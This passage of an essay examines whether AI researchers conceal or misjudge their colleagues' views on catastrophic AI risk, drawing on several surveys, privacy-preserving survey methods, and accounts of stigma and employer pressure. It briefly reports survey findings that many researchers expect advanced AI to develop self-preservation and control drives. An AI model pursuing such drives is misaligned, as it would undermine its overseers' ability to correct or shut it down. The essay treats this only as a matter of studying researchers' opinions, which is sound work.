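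Journalists have reported the results less carefully than the surveyors did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with headlines from January 2024, all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive. It also presents the median answer from a group that disagreed greatly as the view of the whole group.

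Most of the people these teams invited did not respond. In the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader credited the surveyors with trying to reduce this problem but still doubted the results because only 15% had responded. The reader suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Field acknowledges the same possibility about the 2025 survey.

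Differences in response rates could change this result considerably. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely as others to reply to AI Impacts, the 51% it found in 2024 would correspond to about 34% of the people it invited. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they were tired of the subject, it would correspond to about 68%. The worried group is a substantial part of the field in both cases, but the survey doesn't reliably show that it is about half.

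We know least about the private views of researchers at the leading AI companies, whose salaries depend on the models they would be warning about, because they are the hardest to reach with surveys. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks it has probably undercounted them, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which it recruits. About 16% of Field's respondents worked in industry. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

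### Researchers with no settled view

If most researchers who stay quiet about catastrophic risk have never formed an opinion on it, that is enough to explain their silence. A survey that requires them to give a number will then make it look as if they had been hiding their views.

Field's questions about safety concepts give this idea some support. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to 33%. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the paper's results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly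 well or better.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% didn't know that term, at least about 14% must have held the belief without knowing its name, and they could have got it from a film or by thinking about it themselves.

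Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments ought to change people's minds. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a subject. The experiment doesn't support the idea that sceptics would become worried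 if the arguments were explained to them, though it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The answers to AI Impacts' questions about timing are better evidence that researchers' views are unsettled. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their even-odds date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why automating the remaining occupations would take another 56 years. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition may explain part of it. People with carefully worked-out forecasts would not normally give dates so far apart.

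The answers about extinction are much more consistent with each other than the answers about timing. But a respondent might write 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", and could do so consistently without having thought very hard. The quarter of respondents who said 25% or more seem less likely to have answered carelessly.

Academic habits may also keep people from working out a view. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI that October, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. The author thinks academics are still a little more cautious than others about predicting the future. Yet some of them, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon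 enough, and then seem to carry on as before. Their colleagues might not discover this view from watching them, even though they aren't necessarily hiding it.

The lack of a settled view probably explains much of the silence, especially among academics, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Surveyors could find out more by asking respondents how much they have thought about the danger, as they did in the 2016 survey about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. If those who had thought about the danger most gave the same estimates as everyone else, the numbers would be much harder to dismiss as improvised.

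### Comparing private answers with public ones

Even if the 10% median is accurate and every respondent answered sincerely, that would not mean anyone had concealed their views. These surveys recorded only private answers, and the respondents may have told their colleagues the same thing. Anonymity encourages candor, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the answers with what the same people have said in talks and papers.

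Comparing the 51% in the survey with the small number of researchers who have signed a warning or given an interview doesn't show how many censor themselves. Many researchers have said what they think without doing either, and most conference talks are about other subjects.

Pollsters could get around this by asking each researcher for her private estimate, whether she has ever told it to her colleagues, her employer or the public, and if not, why not. Some researchers might be reluctant to admit even that, but pollsters have special techniques for such questions. If 51 out of 100 researchers privately gave an estimate of 10% or more and 40 of those had already said so openly, at most 11 could be hiding their concern, and some of the 11 might have stayed quiet only because nobody had asked them. The NLP Community Metasurvey asked language technology researchers a separate question, which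 was what they thought their colleagues believed.

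## Whether researchers misjudge one another's views

In mid-2022, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, guessed that 37% of their colleagues thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Among those who answered, 36% did think so. These figures come from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which appears to be the only survey in which a broad group of AI researchers gave their own view of catastrophic risk and also estimated their colleagues' views.

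The result counts against pluralistic ignorance about the danger. A minority of researchers were worried, and the average guess of that minority's size was almost exactly right. But the same people badly misjudged one another's views on other subjects, and a group's average guess can be accurate even when its members know little.

### The questions and the guesses

For the survey reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) showed respondents 32 statements between May and June 2022. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each one. The organisers left out a neutral option because they wanted people to pick a side, but respondents could decline to do so by answering that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little.

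After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of active researchers would agree with each one. They chose from five brackets (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the organisers counted every guess as the midpoint of its bracket. An active researcher was anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the 6,323 who could have taken part.

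| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
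| The field's future effect on the world will be good on balance | 71% | 87% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |

Researchers were split over AGI and knew they were. Michael and colleagues add that publishing this result meant researchers could also know that their colleagues knew about the split, which is a step towards common knowledge. They advise anyone writing for the whole field not to take either side of the AGI debate for granted.

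The largest error concerned scaling, the idea that existing methods will solve almost everything given enough data and computing power. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed this, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of the latest large models had given a false impression of what the field thought. A few outspoken enthusiasts could produce such an error, as the vocal students at Vassar may have done.

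The guesses about dubious science look much more like pluralistic ignorance. Two-thirds of respondents thought that most of their field's published work had dubious value, yet the average guess was that fewer than half thought so, an underestimate of 19 percentage points. In the first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) suggest that critics may keep quiet in public, or that people may hear the critics but take them for cranks, and the data don't favour either explanation.

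This error about dubious science makes the catastrophe result more informative, because it shows that the method could detect a large shared misjudgement about an awkward opinion. The method found no large one about catastrophe.

Respondents overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were about the field's overall effect on the world. The first version of the paper suggests that pessimists may get disproportionate attention. But pessimism about the field is not the same as fear of catastrophe, since 23% of respondents thought both that the field would do good on balance and that an AI catastrophe was plausible.

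### Whether the catastrophe guess was luck

People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to choose a bracket near the middle. Michael and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for some of the errors. The same tendency could also make a guess look accurate when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

Across all 32 statements, the average guess missed the actual figure by about 12 percentage points, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. Answering 50% every time would have missed by about 17. The respondents as a group therefore knew something about their field, but not much.

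Individual guesses were less accurate than the group's average guess, because some of the errors cancelled out in the average. The organisers also asked respondents how confident they were in their guesses. The average error was lowest among the "slightly confident", at 18.5 points, and highest among the "completely confident", at 20.9. At every level of confidence, respondents would on average have done slightly better by always choosing the middle bracket.

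Only about 15 people were completely confident, and only the difference between them and the slightly confident was statistically significant. That is too little evidence to show that confidence makes people worse at judging their colleagues, but it is a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know for certain what the field thinks.

For the catastrophe statement, guesses pulled towards the middle would have raised the average, which could have hidden an underestimate. Suppose 40% of respondents had no idea and chose the middle bracket. The other 60%, who had some basis for their guess, would then have to guess about 28% on average for the overall average to be 37%. They would have been underestimating their colleagues' worry by about eight points. Nobody knows how many people chose the middle bracket for this reason, and other respondents must have erred in the opposite direction. If everyone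 had picked the correct bracket, 20–40%, the average would have been 30%.

The accurate average also leaves open what the worried researchers themselves believed, which matters most for whether they speak. These two invented fields would both produce an average guess of about 37%:

- In the first field, the worried 36% guess that half of their colleagues agree with them, and everybody else guesses 30%. The worried have more company in their imagination than in reality, so a fear of being alone can't be what keeps them quiet.
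- In the second, the worried guess 20% and everybody else guesses 47%. The worried feel far more isolated than they are, and many may stay silent for that reason.

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), which makes the first field more likely. Separating the guesses of worried respondents from those of the rest would settle the question.

With 327 respondents, the sampling error on the 36% is about five percentage points either way, not counting any error from an unrepresentative sample. The catastrophe result is therefore good evidence against a gap as large as the one for dubious science, but it can't rule out a gap of five or ten points.

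### Who answered, and when

The survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Michael and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that opinions might already have changed, partly because of the arrival of GPT-4. Researchers have since heard many more colleagues talk about catastrophe. This could have improved their guesses about what colleagues think, or led them to take the most outspoken ones as typical.

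The organisers asked respondents to guess the views of all active researchers but could check the guesses only against the answers of the 5% who responded. The guess of 37% would be 12 points too high if 25% of the whole field found a catastrophe plausible, and 13 points too low if 50% did.

The 5% who responded may not have been typical of the field. Of these, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 8% were from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Almost three-quarters worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about what people inside AI companies think of one another.

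Twitter was also where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey, and about three-quarters used it to follow the field. People who form their picture of the field on Twitter may be good at predicting the opinions of other people on Twitter. Michael and colleagues reply that much of the field's public discussion happens there, so the result is useful even if it describes only that discussion. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim to what researchers know about the colleagues they read, rather than about their colleagues in general.

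The wording also caused trouble, since "plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to likely. Some respondents wrote that an AI could never start a nuclear war because nobody would give it the "big red button", while others thought a mistake by a minor warning system might start one in a tense crisis. Some said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think the 36% probably understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI.

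They argue that vague wording affects the guesses and the answers equally, so the two can still be compared. That holds only if people read a word the same way when guessing as when answering. A respondent might take "plausible" to mean "likely" when giving her own view, but assume that her colleagues will read it as "possible".

### Smaller surveys of people who work on AI safety

No later survey seems to have asked AI researchers in general to estimate their colleagues' views on catastrophic risk. AI Impacts' surveys and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cover respondents' own beliefs. In May 2016, Grace (2016) invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers to its first survey before anyone had seen the results, but this was an informal game open to any reader.

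The closest later evidence comes from a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio, described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents rated statements twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought the alignment community believed. They were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years, and they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making real progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

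AE Studio ran a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Respondents rated how promising various causes were on a five-point scale. They gave AI risk an average of 3.84 but had expected their community to give it 4.43. AE Studio noticed that the expected ranking of causes matched the spending of the movement's large funders more closely than the actual ranking did. Perhaps members had mistaken the funders' priorities for the community's.

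An older example, involving only one person's guess, comes from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's non-profit. In 2017, he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that failure to solve some technical safety problem would make the future permanently and drastically worse. When he surveyed them in 2021, 11 out of 19 (58%) gave a figure above 10% to a similar question. Bensinger (2021) wrote in *Existential risk from AI survey results* that opinion might have shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast doubt on his original claim. MIRI's own staff may have skewed his impression, since their median estimate of the risk on a related question was 70%, compared with 26% for respondents who named other employers.

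In all three cases, people close to AI safety overestimated how alarmed their community was or how urgent it considered the problem. Ruth makes the opposite mistake about her team. The evidence is weak, because AE Studio recruited almost entirely through posts on two online forums and Bensinger heard back from only 44 of the roughly 117 people he contacted. But it suggests that the direction of the error depends on the group, and that in a community organised around a danger, people with mild views may be the ones who feel alone.

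Even people who follow these debates closely disagree about where others stand. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that the people its organisers spoke to had very different intuitions about what alignment researchers believe. Some of them must have been wrong, but errors in different directions wouldn't amount to a shared misjudgement.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and skilled forecasters estimated various risks to humanity. According to an announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, participants who were better at predicting the others' views gave lower estimates of existential risk from every cause they considered. This doesn't show that the lower estimates were right, since predicting people's views and estimating existential risk are different skills.

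### Three ways to ask about an opinion people hide

All of these comparisons assume that respondents gave their own views honestly, which anonymity may not guarantee. One commenter on Bensinger's results recalled taking a 2020 survey that he believed was anonymous and still feeling uneasy about entering 65% where he expected respected people in his community to enter 10%. He entered 65% anyway, but someone else might have entered a lower number. If enough people did so, the survey's "actual" figure would be too low, and an accurate guess about colleagues' views would look like an overestimate.

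Survey researchers have developed techniques for this problem. The numbers in the examples below are all invented.

A list experiment hides a respondent's answer to a sensitive question inside a count. The surveyor randomly divides respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers this year" and "I prefer to work at night". The second sees the same four plus a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If Ruth, in the second group, answers "three", nobody can tell whether the fifth statement was one of her three.

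Because respondents are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.3, the extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement, so about 40% of respondents hold the view. But the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, a list experiment needs roughly 17 times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision.

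It also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that they count honestly. The protection fails for a respondent to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the fifth applies to her. Surveyors therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them.

In randomised response, each respondent instead tosses a coin in private. She answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever she thinks, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" from any respondent might therefore mean only that her coin landed heads.

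The surveyor can still recover the overall figure. If *p* is the share who hold the view, the share who answer "yes" is

*0.5 + 0.5 × p*

If 68% answer "yes", 50 points come from respondents who said so because of the coin flip. The other 18 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so 36% of that half hold the view. This example reuses the Metasurvey's 36% only for convenience. Because of the coin flip, the method needs nearly four times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision.

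Respondents have to follow the coin even when it makes them uncomfortable. Suppose one in ten of those who get heads won't say "yes" to a question about extinction. The share of "yes" answers falls from 68% to 63%, and the surveyor's estimate falls from 36% to 26%. This version of the method also protects only people who hold the view, because anyone who answers "no" reveals that she doesn't. That could be awkward on a safety team where everyone is supposed to be worried. Using a die protects both groups if one number forces a "yes" and another forces a "no".

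Both techniques are hard to use on small groups. The margins of error below are for a view that 36% of people hold, with the same assumption about list counts as before. The two sample sizes are those of the Metasurvey and AI Impacts' latest survey.

| Method | Margin with 327 respondents | Margin with 1,580 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±5 points | ±2 points |
| Randomised response | ±10 points | ±5 points |
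| List experiment | ±22 points | ±10 points |

To find out whether people were hiding their views, a pollster would also have to ask a separate group directly and compare the results, which makes the margin of error even wider. A laboratory with 200 researchers is too small for a useful list experiment, even if all of them take part, and its researchers may have the most reason to hide their views.

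In 2004, the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed rewarding people for honest answers instead of disguising their answers. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, does this even though nobody can check what they really think. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She then receives a score, which the surveyor can convert into money.

For a yes-or-no question, let *x* be the share of people who answer "yes" and *p* be Ruth's prediction of that share. Let *g* be the average of everyone's predictions. (It is a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root.) If Ruth answers "yes", her score is

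*log(x / g) + x × log(p / x) + (1 − x) × log((1 − p) / (1 − x))*

The first term is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. If she answers "no", the surveyor calculates this term from the share of "no" answers and the average prediction for "no". The other two terms score her prediction, adding up to zero if it is exactly right and to less than zero if it is wrong.

Suppose 40% answer "yes" and everybody, including Ruth, predicted 25%. "Yes" was more common than expected, so it earns log(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47. "No" was less common than expected, so it earns log(0.60 / 0.75), or about −0.22. Ruth loses 0.05 for her inaccurate prediction either way. Her total is 0.42 if she admits she is worried and −0.28 if she denies it.

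Ruth doesn't know these results when she answers, so she needs another reason to expect a reward for honesty. Prelec argues that her own opinion is evidence about other people's. Because she is worried, she should think worry is more common than a calm colleague would. She should therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, which makes "yes" the better answer for her. A calm colleague can reason the same way and conclude that "no" is the better answer.

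This reasoning is weakest when a group is in pluralistic ignorance. If Ruth thinks her worry is unusual, she won't treat it as a sign that others are worried. She will expect 25% to answer "yes" and the average prediction to be 25%, so neither answer looks better to her, although an honest one would have scored higher. Prelec's proof requires many respondents who share starting assumptions about the group and care about their scores. Most people won't work through the logarithms and will have to take the surveyor's word that honest answers score higher. The method also doesn't protect anyone from exposure, so a small payment won't persuade someone who thinks she could lose her job over an honest answer.

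In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey that used this method on scientists. They asked more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices and told some of them that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. Those respondents generally admitted to more of these practices than the others did.

No published study seems to have used a list experiment, randomised response or the truth serum to find out what AI researchers think about catastrophic risk. The Metasurvey came closest, because it collected both an opinion and a prediction from each person. Its organisers also promised to donate $10 for each respondent, regardless of their answers. To turn it into a truth serum survey, they would have had to replace the five brackets with exact percentages and base each donation on the respondent's score.

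Prelec and two colleagues later proposed using the same two questions to find correct answers instead of honest ones. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which can work when a well-informed minority knows a fact that most people get wrong. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but warn against treating their own results as a guide to the truth. The rule would be of little use for the catastrophe statement, since agreement was only one point below the average guess.

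## Fear of seeming alarmist or unscientific

Several researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have said that raising the subject can make a scientist look foolish. Documented cases of academics losing a job or having a paper rejected for talking about extinction are much harder to find. Researchers may therefore be overestimating the penalty, much as the Princeton students overestimated their classmates' comfort with drinking.

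### Killer robots and missing data

Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading textbook on AI, told a World Economic Forum meeting that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. He stressed that this was off the record. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Physics Today (2020), he writes that the Daily Telegraph ran his remarks less than two hours later, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. A colleague who saw that article might refuse to make a similar prediction, whatever she believed.

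In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 people with papers at two big machine learning conferences. Gates (2022) reported in a talk that they very commonly complained about Terminator stories and the public's fear of AI. Most had never thought about the world fifty years ahead, and Gates pointed out that their jobs don't reward them for it. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have helped to attract people with no interest in it, but Gates says that very few replied and that those who did were probably friendlier than average.

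The press has also treated worry about AI as a sign that someone doesn't work in the field. After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced fears about AI in the mid-2010s, a magazine ran an article headlined *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. A worried AI researcher who read it would have got the impression that no one else in her field shared her fears.

Scientists also have a respectable reason to hold back, since nobody can measure the danger. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, points out that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments before drawing conclusions. They have no experiments or past record to go on for an AI catastrophe.

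Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio uses Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction to show that caution can mean two things. Fermi saw a chain reaction as a 10% possibility and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while his fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ruth, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, could take either approach. She can truthfully tell a conference that she doesn't expect a catastrophe, and the audience will probably assume she isn't worried. Ordinary scientific caution can hide her worry even if she doesn't fear ridicule.

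That caution ought to apply to reassurance as well. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticises a report by the AI100 project for saying that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He found no argument or evidence for this in the report. If researchers demand evidence from people who predict a disaster but not from people who rule one out, they have some motive other than rigour.

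Russell suspects tribalism, a wish to defend AI against what looked like attacks. The report's contributors may have falsified their views. But some of the researchers Gates interviewed also said that human-level AI would never happen, and they had much less reason to misrepresent their views in a research interview, so at least some people believe this.

### The answers Russell got

Russell collected replies to the risk argument from articles and conferences. Some researchers told him calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others said no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

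Other replies criticized the people who worried. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell likens this to accusing nuclear safety engineers of being "against electricity".

A junior researcher can survive being told that she has the timing wrong, but being called an enemy of her field is more serious. Russell's examples include both kinds of reply, but he picked them to win an argument, so they don't show how often a worried researcher gets the second kind. He was also not a typical target. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Russell could risk writing it because his reputation was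 secure, and the book may have made it easier for people with less to fall back on to voice their concerns.

### Why Bengio came to the subject late

Bengio read a draft of Russell's book and understood the argument, but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". At the time he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too limited to frighten anyone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2023. He then estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

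Bengio also describes an emotional obstacle. He had built his career and identity around doing something useful for humanity, and it hurt to think he might have contributed to something destructive. He says people in that position brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. In an interview for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to being told you have been building a bomb.

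Bengio had little worry to hide in 2019, so this isn't self-censorship. An anonymous survey would have correctly recorded him as fairly calm. The discomfort he describes affects what people let themselves believe, and promising them anonymity can't undo that effect.

It's hard to say how much the discomfort mattered. Bengio's forecast changed at the same time as his feelings, and a much shorter timeline would worry most people. He is also looking back on a view he now considers mistaken, so he could easily mistake a reasonable judgement for evasion. He warns that people on both sides, including himself, are prone to self-serving bias. Someone who has publicly questioned his life's work might also find it hard to change his mind again.

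### Felt pressure and actual penalties

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations he had while a student in Tübingen, mostly with PhD students. The academics knew that working on AI safety might leave them unable to publish, or mean that other academics wouldn't take them seriously. They took Hobbhahn less seriously if he began with existential risk, and some suspected that he wanted attention. The few professors he met tended to be the most dismissive. He thinks their status may have depended on their existing research, but also that they had watched earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing.

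*Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts by an AI professor, describes students at every conference who wanted to work on alignment and whose professors told them it was a waste of time. Students had heard the same about deep learning in its early days. The professor recalls having to offer the rest of the field an "x-risk-free" version of AI safety. Researchers who were worried about extinction would drop hints first to see how others reacted, so they could look for people who shared their worry without being the first to say it.

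Supervisors write references and help decide whom to hire, so their disapproval can harm a researcher's career. But neither account describes a specific paper rejected, or a candidate turned down, because of a statement about catastrophe. Ridicule is easier to document. In a 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni quoted an anonymous fellow of a leading AI society who called the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a book on superintelligence, a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom.

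Surveys suggest that open hostility is a minority view. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Yet a small minority can be enough to worry a job applicant, because one determined opponent on a hiring committee can block a candidate. If a committee's five members were drawn at random from such a group, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one held that view.

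Researchers' silence can look like fear when it has another cause. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Duvenaud, a professor in Toronto, says that he abandoned safety papers halfway because their points had come to seem obvious. Other people then published almost the same papers, which turned out to be useful. An outsider who knew only that he was worried and had published little on safety might have blamed stigma.

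### Softening the message on purpose

A researcher who isn't afraid for herself may still soften her words because she thinks a milder statement will achieve more. Hobbhahn advises starting with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see inside a neural network, and he generally left out existential risk unless somebody asked. He noticed that he was sceptical when people claimed that nuclear power plants or fertiliser would end civilisation, because he couldn't picture how. A listener who has never heard how AI might cause extinction is in the same position, and explaining what could go wrong gives her something to assess. If she decides the subject is serious, she may later review safety papers fairly or help to fund them, even if she never works on it.

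Hobbhahn's approach is the best case for measured language, and it doesn't require anyone to say something false. It also suits researchers who are unsure. Bengio objects both to people who say doom is certain and to those who dismiss the danger as science fiction.

Nate Soares argues for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners notice shame and treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems to. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests, who had been softening their words, to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official, who was already more alarmed than the guests sounded, replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

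Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Five of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. But most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who liked the book in private wouldn't endorse it in public. Praise from someone like Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US central bank, is weak evidence of what a junior AI researcher would risk by being blunt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thinks that not seeming ashamed is mostly a matter of personal confidence. If so, the speaker's manner may matter more than how much she claims. Soares says that by courage he means the content of what people say.

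Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047 disagree about why it failed. The vetoed California bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the bill had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, since nobody who expected extinction would ask only for annual reports. He concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations. The book's reception surprised the friend, who still points out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

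The friend has a point. If each person's willingness to listen depends on how many others have already spoken, restraint could have been right in 2023 and too timid two years later. Restraint also leaves other people misinformed. If Daniel hears ten experts calmly discuss technical faults, he will conclude that none of them fears extinction. He could at least find out Hobbhahn's view by asking. The guest who named Iran as the worry would have misled him if the guest really feared extinction.

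### When alarm pays

A researcher whose grant or following depends on people believing AI is dangerous has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Duvenaud said in 2022 that AI safety had more money than people in the field knew how to spend, and he predicted that the field would become high-status and attract people who cared more about status than results. Hobbhahn saw a milder version of this in people who relabelled their existing research as safety work to get credit, and he admits to having done it himself.

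AI companies may also benefit if warnings serve as advertising. Qureshi summarises an interview with a journalist, Jasmine, whose editors had a bad experience with the cryptocurrency boom. When she writes about what AI can do, they almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" Some politicians suspect a different commercial motive. Soares quotes J.D. Vance's complaint that regulation would entrench existing technology companies.

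Marketing could plausibly explain why an executive issues vague warnings about a product he continues to sell. It is a poor explanation for Russell, who worked at a university and warned about the whole direction of AI research, or for Alan Turing, who worried about intelligent machines before there was an AI industry. It also fits badly with a demand that companies stop building the product. A warning can be both sincere and good for sales, and whether it helps a company has no bearing on whether it is true.

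The suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing can keep researchers quiet. A researcher who tells the public that disaster is coming and then applies for money to prevent it knows that the warning may look self-serving.

### Telling the two pressures apart

Public statements alone can't show which pressure is stronger, because a researcher who publicly says 10% might privately believe 30% or 1%. A surveyor could randomly divide researchers into three groups and ask each person for a probability of catastrophe. The first group would answer anonymously, the second would be told that colleagues will see their names and answers, and the third would be told that a funder of safety research will see them. If the median answers were 10%, 5% and 15%, researchers would be understating their worry to colleagues and overstating it to funders. If all three were 10%, neither audience would have much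 effect on the typical answer. No published study seems to have tried this.

Jasmine suggests asking companies, academics, independent experts and both political parties, and thinks a claim that many of them accept is probably not hype. This is a good check on one company's sales talk, since its rivals and critics don't profit from it. It works less well if the groups read the same essays or share a funder. A researcher's actions are also evidence of her motives. If she gives up pay to issue a warning, she is unlikely to be doing it for the money, though she may still want attention.

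An editor could measure the penalty itself by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in a paragraph about extinction. This would take many reviewers. With 100 per version, a fall in the share recommending acceptance from 40% to 30% would be within the margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 per version, the margin would be just under 7 points.

### Whether the stigma had weakened by 2026

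The subject had probably become easier to raise even before ChatGPT. Hobbhahn found his conversations in 2022 much more fruitful than those three years earlier, partly because AI had improved enough for people to imagine the danger. He adds that he had also become more senior and better at explaining it. *Diary of a Doomer* describes a similar change from 2021 onwards, when long-established professors began to approach its author with fears of extinction. Worried people would seek out someone known to share their worry, so the author probably saw a bigger change than most researchers did.

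The broad agreement among Field's respondents suggests that catastrophic risk had become a respectable topic in surveys by 2025. Qureshi reports that policymakers and philanthropists are quickly starting to take a wider range of ideas about AI seriously. There is less evidence from universities in 2026, though the academic at FAR.AI's event still noticed some reluctance to speculate.

Much of this new respectability may apply to alignment as an engineering problem. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, the usual attitude among researchers became that alignment was of course a problem, but not an existential risk. Field also notes that online arguments had become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. A doctoral student in 2026 could probably present a paper on alignment without embarrassment, but it's less clear that she could tell a hiring committee there was a 10% chance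 of extinction and still expect to get the job.

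## Employer pressure and legal protection

Employers often put their restrictions on speech in writing, which makes them easier to document than a hiring committee's dislike of talk about extinction. Since 2024, people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed contract terms that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. These terms are the firmest evidence so far that some researchers risked a penalty for speaking, but they don't show how many of those researchers had concerns they kept to themselves.

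### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

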